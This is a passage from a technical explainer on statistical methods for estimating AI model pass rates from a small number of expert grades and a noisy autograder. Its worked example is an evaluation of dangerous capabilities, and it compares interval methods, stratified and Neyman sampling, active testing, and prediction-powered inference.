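|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.0% to 30.4% |

Only the normal approximation rules out 25%, so the last three methods lead to the same decision.

### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true pass rate was known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

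The normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely, especially in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly because it can't produce a pass that the sample doesn't contain. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage at every dataset size. The exact interval contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but was wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals. The exact interval is still a reasonable choice in a test for dangerous capabilities. In the example above, its upper end is only 1.6 points higher than Wilson's, and its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, provided the grades are independent.

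Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that came in groups, which is closer to grading several outputs per task. In small datasets, the normal interval did not reach the right coverage, with or without clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached it at every dataset size.

However, that model had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that had generated the data, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also generated data from other distributions while keeping the original prior for the analysis. Bayesian coverage was generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals, and often better. This is reassuring, but weaker than showing that the intervals cover the truth 95% of the time.

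*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions. They still argue for switching to alternatives, which they say are just as easy to use and do no worse on large datasets. For the 100 grades in the invented evaluation, switching changes the interval less than allowing for clustering does. With 20 passes, the Wilson interval is 13% to 29% instead of 12% to 28%, while allowing for clustering moves each end by about 5 points.

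### Sharing information across tasks

Estimating a task's pass rate from its five grades alone would be very noisy. Pooling all 100 grades into one rate would be more precise, but it assumes that every task is equally hard. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each task its own pass rate, assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together.

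Suppose the common distribution is a beta distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 25 points. Estimating a task's pass rate is then like adding about 1.6 imaginary grades, 20% of them passes, to the real ones. A task with five passes out of five gets an estimate of 81% instead of 100%, and a task with no passes out of five gets 5% instead of zero. A task with one grade, a pass, gets 51%. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage, and it weakens as real grades accumulate.

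*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package from AISI for fitting such models. In one example, four language models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, about ten times per task in each configuration. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek likewise found that repeated runs varied more than coin-flipping would predict, and that a similar model improved the fit.

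In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two subjects. The difference comes from a choice of what to estimate, though Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction. The plain average gives every question equal weight, while the HiBayES figure gives every subject equal weight. An evaluator could get the second figure without HiBayES by averaging the two subject scores.

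Luettgau and colleagues say their approach works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It can produce an estimate from so few, but the estimate then depends more on the model's assumptions. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior made it very unlikely that the spread between subjects exceeded 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 3 points near a 20% pass rate. The true gap was far larger, but there were thousands of answers, enough to outweigh the prior. If an evaluator used the same prior for 20 tasks with five grades each, the data might not outweigh it. The model could then underestimate how much the tasks differ, treat the 100 grades as nearly independent, and give an error closer to 4.0 points than to 6.4.

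Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least an explicit assumption that others can criticise. They advise checking beforehand what results the prior implies. The evaluator also has to check that the fitting procedure has converged, which takes more skill than calculating a standard error. A reasonable precaution is to refit the model with a much wider prior and report both intervals if they differ.

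*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, when data were scarce, hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability is useful if the estimates are right, but a model with a strong prior will give stable estimates even when the prior is wrong.

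Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule is risky with few expert grades. For example, it would treat a model with an interval of 5% to 40% as equivalent to one with an interval of 15% to 25%, even though the first could be twice as capable as the second.

Shrinkage can lead an evaluator to underestimate a dangerous capability. If a model reliably passes one task out of 20 but fails most of the others, those failures will pull the hierarchical estimate for that task too low. Lowering the estimate makes sense if the passes were partly luck. But if the task is different in kind, perhaps because it uses a technique that the other 19 don't, the others are a poor guide to it. The evaluator should show the raw count for each task next to the shrunken estimate, and have experts grade a few more outputs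 on any task where the two are far apart.

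## Grading some outputs more often than others

A simple random sample of 100 outputs would include about 70 that the autograder did not flag. Experts would fail about 68 of those, so they would spend most of their time confirming what the autograder had suggested. The evaluator can get a more precise pass rate for the same money by using the autograder's flags to decide which outputs the experts read. The pass rate can still be calculated from expert grades alone, although some methods also use the automatic scores.

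### Sampling within groups

In stratified sampling, the evaluator first divides the outputs into groups, or strata, using a cheap signal that is available for every output. Here the signal is the autograder's flag, which gives one group of 300 and another of 700. The evaluator then draws a random sample within each group for the experts to grade. Finally, the evaluator averages the groups' pass rates, weighting each by the group's share of the pool:

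estimated pass rate = 0.3 × pass rate among graded flagged outputs + 0.7 × pass rate among graded unflagged outputs

The simplest way to divide the 100 grades is in proportion to group size, with 30 for flagged outputs and 70 for unflagged ones. If 18 of the 30 and 2 of the 70 pass, the estimated pass rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 2.9%, or 20%.

A simple random sample might include 22 flagged outputs or 38, and the estimate would move with that number because flagged outputs pass far more often. Fixing the number at 30 leaves only the luck of the draw within each group. The variance of a single grade is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 among flagged outputs and about 0.028 among unflagged ones. To get the error, the evaluator multiplies each variance by the square of the group's weight and divides by the number of grades in the group:

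standard error = √(0.3² × 0.24/30 + 0.7² × 0.028/70) = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

That compares with 4.0 points for simple random sampling, which would need about 175 grades to do as well.

This method works even if the autograder makes mistakes. Four in ten of its flags are wrong, but the estimate is still unbiased because experts supply every grade and the evaluator knows the size of each group. If the flags were pure noise, both groups would have the same pass rate and the error would return to about 4.0 points. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit varied similarly when they grouped images by how confident a classifier was in its answers. Compared with simple random sampling, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels on one dataset, about a fifth as many on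 another, and no fewer on a third.

These gains apply to the 1,000 outputs in the pool. The error for the wider family of tasks falls much less, because better sampling doesn't fix the shortage of tasks. Even with the best split of the grades, described next, that error would fall from just under 7 points to just over 6.

### Grading more where grades vary more

Most unflagged outputs fail, so an extra grade there usually adds little. Flagged outputs are much less predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.49 per grade, compared with 0.167 for unflagged ones. Neyman allocation sets the number of grades for each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The products are 300 × 0.49 = 147 for flagged outputs and 700 × 0.167 = 117 for unflagged ones, so they get 56 and 44 of the 100 grades. This reduces the error to 2.6 points, which would take about 230 randomly chosen grades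 to match.

| Flagged outputs graded | Unflagged outputs graded | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.7 |
| 56 | 44 | 2.6 |
| 70 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.0 |

Splits close to the best one give nearly the same error, but an extreme split, such as 90 flagged outputs and 10 unflagged ones, gives an error as large as simple random sampling does.

When the split is not proportional, the evaluator has to weight each group's pass rate by that group's share of all outputs. Under Neyman allocation, about 35 of the 100 graded outputs would pass, but reporting a pass rate of 35% would be wrong by 15 percentage points. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a similar sampling design to check an automatic judge against experts. The researchers took the same number of items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the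 judge's possible scores, so that borderline answers were well represented. They note that the resulting figures describe the judge's reliability on that sample, not its average agreement with experts over the raw output. They also left the judge's scores off the experts' sheets. An evaluator who samples by flag should likewise hide the flags and shuffle the two groups together, because seeing the flag could influence the grade.

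The main difficulty with Neyman allocation is that the evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations before the experts start grading. Suppose the evaluator trusts the autograder too much and assumes that only one unflagged output in 1,000 would pass. The formula then assigns 87 grades to flagged outputs and 13 to unflagged ones, which gives an error of 3.6 points. That error is larger than the one from proportional sampling, which requires no assumption about the pass rates.

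The evaluator could estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, but a small pilot can give inaccurate estimates. If experts first grade ten unflagged outputs, there is a 75% chance that none passes. If none does, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns no more grades to the group. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman quotas less efficient than equal ones.

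Reusing the pilot grades in the final estimate can also make it too low on average. If the pilot happens to include no passes among unflagged outputs, the evaluator grades few additional ones and the estimate stays low. If it happens to include too many, the evaluator grades more, and the extra grades pull the estimate back down.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested these choices on human judgments that other researchers had released. Three datasets recorded which of two responses people preferred, and a fourth recorded whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. The researchers hid the judgments, revealed only the limited number that each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the full set. Unequal quotas reduced the error in some cases but increased it when the automatic judge was confident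 and people's judgments still varied.

Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried using pilots cautiously, by pulling the learned quotas towards quotas based on the automatic scores alone. The adjusted quotas beat the score-only quotas for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preferences. In the question-answering tests, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of similar scores, and asking for evidence before doing anything more elaborate.

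That is sensible general advice, though an evaluator with a reasonably good autograder could move some way towards an equal split without a pilot. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that departing from proportional sampling gives the largest savings when a language model predicts human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others.

Even with 44 grades from the unflagged group, the interval can be too narrow. There is about a 27% chance that none of the 44 outputs passes, and the normal approximation then gives the group an interval of zero width. An exact interval would extend from 0% to 8%. Since the group makes up 70% of the pool, passes that the autograder missed could add as much as 5.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

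### A separate probability for every output

An evaluator can go further and give each output its own chance of selection, based for instance on the autograder's score, the length of the plan and the task. Some outputs are then more likely to reach the experts than others, and the evaluator corrects for this by dividing each grade by the output's selection probability. With *N* outputs in the pool, *y* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *π* for the selection probability:

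estimated pass rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y*/*π* over all graded outputs

The inverse-probability-weighted estimator, also known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, weights each graded output by one divided by its chance of selection. Stratified sampling is a special case. Under Neyman allocation, a flagged output has a 56/300 chance of selection, so each pass counts as 5.36 passes. An unflagged output has a 44/700 chance, so each pass counts as 15.9. If 34 flagged outputs and one unflagged output pass, the estimated number of passes in the pool is 34 × 5.36 + 15.9 = 198, and the estimated pass rate is 19.8%.

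To see why the estimator is unbiased, consider an output that experts would pass and that has a 5% chance of selection. If the sampling were repeated many times, this output would count as 20 passes in 5% of samples and zero in the rest, which averages to one. An output that experts would fail always counts as zero. Adding up these averages over the whole pool gives the true number of passes.

The argument holds for any probabilities, as long as the evaluator knows them and none is zero. A computer should draw the outputs and record the probabilities, because if a person picks whatever looks interesting, the evaluator has no known probability to divide by.

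An estimate that is right on average can still be unreliable. Suppose the autograder is so confident that one of the 20 passes it misses is a fail that the evaluator gives that output a selection probability of 0.1%. In 999 evaluations out of 1,000, the experts never see the output, and the estimate is a little too low. In the other one, the output counts as 1,000 passes and adds 100 points to the estimate, bringing it to around 120%. This one output raises the standard error from 2.6 points to about 4.1, which more than cancels the gain from careful sampling. The evaluator probably wouldn't notice, because a standard error calculated from the sample reveals the problem only if the sample includes that output.

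The usual remedy is to mix in some uniform sampling. If the evaluator chooses 10 of the 100 outputs to be graded uniformly at random, every output has at least a 1% chance of selection, so no single pass can add more than 10 points to the estimate. This protects against an overconfident autograder, at the small sacrifice of a few grades spent on outputs that are probably uninformative.

### Grading only the most dangerous-looking outputs

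Experts need to grade some unflagged outputs to estimate the model's pass rate. This may seem wasteful if the worry is that the model can write a workable plan, since it takes 44 hours and only one or two of those outputs will pass. But suppose the experts instead grade only the 100 outputs with the highest autograder scores and pass 80 of them. No weighting can turn that 80% into the model's pass rate, because the other 900 outputs had no chance of selection. At least 80 of the 1,000 outputs pass and at least 20 fail, so the pass rate is between 8% and 98%.

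Drawing the 100 at random from the flagged outputs would help, but not enough. If 60% of them pass, flagged outputs contribute about 18 points to the pool's pass rate. The unflagged outputs could add anywhere from zero to 70 points. The evaluator might assume that the autograder misses no passing outputs, but can't test that assumption with these grades. The assumption is least safe for plans that take a valid route missing from the rubric, since an autograder that follows the rubric would tend to fail them.

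The same selection makes models hard to compare. Two models with true pass rates of 20% and 40% could each have 80 passes among their top 100 outputs, and the evaluation would show no difference between them.

Looking for the worst outputs is still worthwhile because even one workable plan shows that the model can produce one, whatever the pass rate. The evaluator can do this and still get an unbiased pass rate by having the experts grade all of the 20 highest-scoring outputs and a random 80 of the other 980. Each pass among the top 20 counts once in the estimate, because those outputs were certain to be selected.

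### Letting each grade guide the next

In the designs described so far, the evaluator sets the selection probabilities before the main grading begins. In active testing, each grade can change which output the evaluator grades next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed the method in *Active Testing* (2021) for ordinary machine-learning models, to reduce the work of finding correct labels for test items.

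Their method uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels of items that nobody has graded yet. It uses these predictions to estimate the tested model's likely error on each of those items, then draws the next item to grade with probability proportional to that estimate. Once an item has its true label, the researchers can retrain the surrogate on it and repeat the process until the budget runs out.

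Looking for errors does not distort the estimated average, because the weights correct for the uneven selection. Suppose the same idea were applied to passes in the invented evaluation, and the evaluator somehow knew which 200 outputs would pass and drew one of them at random. Its selection probability would be 1/200, so a single grade would give a weighted estimate of 200/1,000, or exactly 20%. Nobody has such knowledge, but the closer the surrogate's predictions come to it, the fewer labels the evaluator needs.

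The correction is slightly more complicated than inverse-probability weighting because the pool shrinks after every draw. For the *m*-th of *M* labels, drawn with probability *q* from the items that remain, the weight is:

1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

Under uniform sampling, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 items with 100 labels, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.55 if its probability was twice the uniform one, and 4.6 if it was a fifth of the uniform one. Kossen and colleagues kept every probability at or above a fifth of the uniform one. Without the weights, the method overestimated the model's error, because it picks the items the model is least sure about more often, and those tend to be harder than average.

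Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two easier image classification datasets, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories. But it did worse than random sampling in one experiment that used the tested model's own confidence to choose what to label, so Kossen and colleagues advise using a separate surrogate model.

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the models are large. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and leaving it unchanged after that. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times larger. Across four short-text classification datasets, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error in the median case was 32% lower than with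 random sampling. Random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction.

The method failed for one combination of models on a set of film reviews, and the researchers traced the failure to incorrect labels. Of the 45 examples where the tested model appeared most wrong, 75% were mislabeled, and the problem disappeared once the researchers filtered out examples with high apparent errors. Expert grades are also sometimes wrong, and unequal weights magnify some of the mistakes. Under the Neyman allocation above, wrongly passing one unflagged output would add 1.6 points to the estimated pass rate, about three times as much as the same mistake on a flagged output.

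Berrada and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the size of the error from a single run, which matters because a real evaluator runs the test only once. This estimate became fairly reliable after about 100 labels, which is the entire budget in the invented evaluation.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to adapt this approach to models that write out their answers, and found that it did no better than random sampling. They attribute this to the weights given to some questions. Small surrogates were often confident about questions on which the tested model was unsure, so those questions were unlikely to be selected, and when they were, their large weights made them dominate the estimate.

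Their alternative uses groups again. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the program divides the rest into four groups by the amount of disagreement. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75), where *p* is the average share of answers that match the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. By comparison, Neyman allocation samples flagged outputs at three times the rate of unflagged ones in the invented evaluation.

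On four benchmarks, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average). One benchmark needed 144 labels instead of 200, and another needed 22 instead of 30. For one pair of models, sampling from the same groups in proportion to their size reduced squared error to 91% of random sampling's, while the new quotas reduced it to 84%. Five groups worked better than two or eight, because two groups mixed easy and hard questions and eight left too few labels in each.

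This would be hard to apply to laboratory plans. A program can easily tell whether ten answers to a multiple-choice question agree, but ten workable plans may have little in common. The signal also has only one value per question, so all 50 outputs on a task in the invented evaluation would fall into the same group. It could help an evaluator choose between tasks, but not tell good plans from bad ones within a task.

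### Borrowing from earlier models

Evaluators often run the same tasks on one model after another. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes a method called Factorized Active Querying that uses the results from earlier models. It represents each model by a short list of numbers, which can be thought of as its strengths, and each question by a corresponding list of the strengths it requires. The better the two lists match, the higher the predicted chance that the model answers correctly.

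The method initially assumes that a new model has the average strengths of earlier ones. It picks a question, checks whether the model gets it right, updates its estimate of the model's strengths and picks another. Early on, it favours questions that reveal the most about those strengths, and later it favours questions whose outcome is hardest to predict. By default, it spreads 5% of the selection probability evenly across the questions. With 100 grades from a pool of 1,000, that would limit the effect of any one grade to about 20 points.

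The final estimate averages the predicted results over all questions, then corrects that average using the differences between predicted and actual results on the graded questions. Each difference is weighted by the inverse of the question's probability of being graded. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the idea of strengths is wrong, though the method then saves less grading.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a public leaderboard with results for about 4,400 models. They used the older half of the models as history and estimated the scores of the newer half, observing between 2.5% and 25% of the questions. With complete history, the method was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On a benchmark with no history, where the method relied on similar questions elsewhere, the gain was at most a factor of 1.32.

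An evaluator of laboratory plans would probably be much closer to the second situation. They may have expert grades for a handful of earlier models, all of which may have failed the hardest tasks. Those grades would be little help in predicting which of those tasks a stronger model will pass first.

The gains of four to five times also came from samples larger than 100 expert grades. The smallest budgets in the tests with complete history were over 200 questions. The intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation. Wu and colleagues calculated that one simple interval guaranteed to work at any sample size would extend 157 percentage points to either side of the estimate, even with 1,200 labels.

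| Method | Test data | Labels used | Gain over random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active testing (Kossen and colleagues) | Three image datasets | Up to 500 from pools of 1,000 | 2 to 4 times fewer labels |
| Active testing for language models (Berrada and colleagues) | Four text-classification datasets | Up to 400 from pools of 2,200 to 10,000 | 32% lower squared error (median) |
| Approximate Neyman allocation (Liu, Liu and colleagues) | Four question benchmarks | 22 to 266 from pools of 198 to 12,032 | 15% to 28% fewer labels |
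| Factorized Active Querying (Wu and colleagues) | Leaderboard results on two sets of benchmarks | 2.5% to 25% of about 9,500 or 12,000 questions | Up to 5 times the effective sample size with full history |

All four tests used known answers or recorded results instead of new expert grades. This let the researchers check each estimate against the full dataset, but it leaves the savings untested on long plans that specialists have to read. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe their method as saving expert annotation, but they chose benchmarks with checkable answers because noise in grading open-ended answers would have obscured the results.

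Choosing one output at a time is also impractical when experts grade in parallel, because four specialists can't wait for a fifth to finish before they get their next output. Fogliato and colleagues considered only methods that choose the whole sample in advance, because organisations typically contract out labelling and have it done all at once. An evaluator with three weeks before a release could update the selection after every 20 grades or so, but a single stratified draw is easier to organise and much easier for an outsider to check.

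## Combining a few expert grades with many automatic ones

So far, the evaluator has mostly used the autograder to choose which outputs the experts read. The autograder's 1,000 grades can also help estimate the pass rate, even though many are wrong, provided the expert grades show how far off they are on average.

### More automatic grades, same mistake

In the invented evaluation, the autograder's estimate is 30%, but the true rate is 20%. Treating the 1,000 outputs as independent gives a 95% interval of 27% to 33%. With 10,000 outputs, the interval would narrow to 29% to 31%, which still excludes the true rate.

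The size of the error depends on how good the model is. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the autograder flags 90% of passes and 15% of fails:

autograder's rate = 0.90 × pass rate + 0.15 × (1 − pass rate)

A model that never produces a workable plan would score 15%, and one that always does would score 90%. Two models with true pass rates of 20% and 40% would score 30% and 45%, so the scores would understate the gap between them by a quarter.

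That assumes the autograder makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. If it doesn't, even the ranking can be wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove this for a judge (their word for an autograder) whose own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

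### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

If the evaluator knows the autograder's sensitivity and specificity, the pass rate is the only unknown in the equation above. Solving for it gives:

pass rate = (autograder's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.20

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

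In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from the graded sample. Among 100 random outputs, about 20 pass and 80 fail, so the sensitivity estimate comes from only 20 outputs. Chance variation in the sample can also change the estimated pass rate a lot. On average, the autograder would wrongly flag 12 of the 80 fails. If it happens to flag 16, the estimated specificity falls to 80% and the estimated pass rate to 14%. If it flags 8, the estimated pass rate rises to 25%. The formula can produce a negative pass rate when the autograder's overall flag rate is lower than its estimated rate of wrong flags.

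Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of this estimate. For a pool whose automatic grades are all known, it reduces to:

variance = (0.8² × 0.85 × 0.15/80 + 0.2² × 0.90 × 0.10/20) / 0.75² = 0.0021

The standard error is the square root of this, or 4.6 points. The expert grades alone give 4.0, so here the correction is worse than ignoring the autograder. This is because the correction uses the expert grades only to measure the autograder's mistakes and ignores that about 20 of the 100 outputs passed. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more attractive when earlier work provides good estimates of the error rates, although those may not hold for a new model.

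### Correcting the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator takes the autograder's rate over all outputs and adds the average gap between expert and automatic grades in the sample:

estimate = autograder's rate over all outputs + average of (expert grade − autograder grade) over the graded sample

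Suppose that experts pass 23 of the 100 outputs they read, and the autograder passes 34 of the same 100. The experts' rate is 11 points lower, so we subtract 11 points from the autograder's 30% pass rate on all outputs and estimate 19%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the autograder is, because the gap in a random sample equals, on average, the gap across all outputs.

To find the standard error, consider the gap for each of the 1,000 outputs. It is +1 for the 20 passes that the autograder misses, −1 for the 120 fails that it wrongly flags, and 0 for the other 860. The average is −0.10 and the average square is 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The autograder's rate over the whole pool adds no sampling error, since the evaluator has every automatic grade. With 100 expert grades:

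standard error = √(0.13/100) = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

This is only slightly better than 4.0, because the method counts each flag as a full pass even though four in ten flags are wrong. With a worse autograder, the method could easily do worse than the expert grades alone.

### Giving the autograder the right weight

The weighted form of the method, often called PPI++, solves this by using only part of the automatic correction:

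estimate = expert pass rate in the sample + *w* × (autograder's rate over all outputs − autograder's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 leaves out the autograder's grades, and a weight of 1 gives the previous method. In the same example, the sample contains more flagged outputs than it should (34% instead of 30%), so the expert pass rate of 23% is probably a little high. With a weight of 0.57, the evaluator lowers it by 0.57 × 4 percentage points, to 20.7%.

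The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of grades move together. Their covariance is the share of outputs that both would pass minus the product of their separate rates, or 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.12. The expert grades have a variance of 0.16 and the automatic grades have a variance of 0.21. For any weight, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (0.16 − 2*w* × 0.12 + *w*² × 0.21)/100

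This is smallest at *w* = 0.12/0.21, or 0.57, where the standard error is 3.0 points. This weight is the difference between the pass rates of flagged outputs (60%) and unflagged ones (about 3%), so each extra flag raises the expected number of passes by 0.57.

| Method, with 100 random expert grades | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around an estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 4.0 | 12% to 28% |
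| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 | 11% to 29% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.6 | 13% to 27% |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 3.0 | 14% to 26% |

None of these intervals rules out a pass rate of 25%, the threshold in the earlier example.

The saving in expert grades depends on the correlation between expert and automatic grades. The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which here is 0.12²/(0.16 × 0.21), or 0.43. With the best weight, the variance is the expert-only variance times (1 − squared correlation). The evaluator would therefore need this many times more expert grades to do as well without the autograder:

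saving = 1/(1 − squared correlation) = 1/(1 − 0.43) = 1.75

So 100 expert grades are as informative as 175. Stratified sampling in proportion to group size also gave an error of 3.0 points. The errors match because, when the autograder gives only a flag, both methods use it to give flagged and unflagged outputs their proper share of the estimate. Stratified sampling does this before the experts grade anything, and the other method does it afterwards. An evaluator who has already stratified by flag can't multiply the two savings together, because the flag is the same for every output within a group. A more detailed automatic score might still help within groups.

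The weighted correction is useful when the autograder becomes available late or the experts have already graded a random sample. If the autograder's flags are available before the experts start grading, using Neyman allocation to choose which outputs they grade is simpler and gives an error of 2.6 points. Neither approach helps much with the wider family of tasks.

### Why a weak judge can at most double the value of expert grades

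Adding more automatic grades can't raise the saving to ten or a hundred times, because the saving formula is already for the case where they are plentiful. Only a higher correlation increases the saving. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can do better than the weighted method if it uses only the grades and not the content of the outputs.

They then prove that the saving is at most a factor of two when the judge is roughly no better than the model it judges. More precisely, the proof assumes that experts and judge both give pass-or-fail grades, that experts grade a random sample, and that the judge agrees with the experts on at least 50% of outputs but no more than the model's pass rate. The squared correlation is then at most 0.5, so the saving is at most 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2.

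To see why, suppose experts pass 90 of a model's 100 outputs and a judge disagrees with them on ten. Even if the judge catches all ten fails, it also fails ten outputs that the experts passed, and the saving is 1.8. A judge with the same 90% agreement that misses about half of the fails would give a saving of only 1.2.

The invented evaluation doesn't meet the conditions, because agreement is 86% and the pass rate is only 20%. No model that passes less than half the time can meet them as written. But swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the correlation, so the same cap applies when agreement is between 50% and the fail rate, which here is 80%. The autograder makes 140 mistakes and there are 200 passes, so agreement is slightly above the fail rate and the cap doesn't apply, though the saving of 1.75 is below 2 anyway. Raising the autograder's specificity to 95% would increase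 the saving to 3.1.

The saving shrinks when passes are rarer. If experts would pass only 2% of outputs, an autograder with the original sensitivity and specificity would make far more mistakes than there are passes, and the saving would drop to about 1.09. A fairly accurate autograder may therefore save hardly any expert time on the most dangerous tasks, where models seldom succeed.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving either. Suppose experts would pass 2.5% of outputs and an autograder passes 2.5% at random. The two agree about 95% of the time because both nearly always give a fail, but the autograder's grades carry no information about the experts' grades, so there is no saving. An evaluator should report the correlation alongside the agreement rate.

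Dorner and colleagues tested the cap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail judging, savings exceeded a factor of 2 only when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU they were often well below that. They also reviewed earlier studies of language-model judges, in which adding the judge's grades rarely helped more than collecting 50% more expert grades would have.

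### Graded scores, rubrics and reference answers

An autograder can give a probability or a score out of ten instead of a flag, so its output can reflect uncertainty. This usually helps, but the factor-of-two cap on savings can still apply. Dorner and colleagues first recalibrate each score, replacing it with the actual pass rate among outputs that received that score. If the average probability that these recalibrated scores give to the correct grade is no higher than the model's pass rate, the weighted method can't save more than a factor of two. In their MMLU test, probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B gave larger savings than its yes-or-no judgements for every model tested. The saving stayed below a factor of two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly exceeded it for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

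A better judge raises the limit gradually. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the weighted method can reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most a factor of four.

The proof of the cap doesn't cover expert grades on a scale, since it assumes that experts pass or fail each output. The saving formula extends to an average score, but a large saving there may not carry over to the pass rate, because an autograder could be good at telling poor plans from decent ones but bad at telling decent plans from workable ones.

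The conditions concern only how often the judge is right, so they also apply to judges given a rubric or reference answer. But the argument comparing judge and model assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues make exceptions for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do and for tasks with enough data to train a specialised grader. A good rubric or reference answer may bring a hard task under the first exception by making it easy to judge. For a laboratory plan, this seems plausible when the fatal mistakes are known in advance, and less so when a valid plan can look nothing like the reference answer.

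A shared rubric can also introduce errors that no correction can fix. If the rubric is flawed, both the experts and the autograder will give the sourdough recipe from the earlier example a failing grade. Their grades will correlate well, so the interval will be narrow, but the estimate will be too low. Prediction-powered inference corrects the autograder towards the expert grades, so any mistake in those grades carries over to the estimate.

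### When the autograder is poor

Chen and colleagues recommend weighted prediction-powered inference, or an equivalent estimator that replaces each automatic grade with the expert pass rate among outputs that received that grade. They prove that for pass-or-fail grades the two are equally precise in large samples, and that even unweighted prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. For graded scores, the replacement estimator can do better than the weighted method because the chance of a pass may not change linearly with the score.

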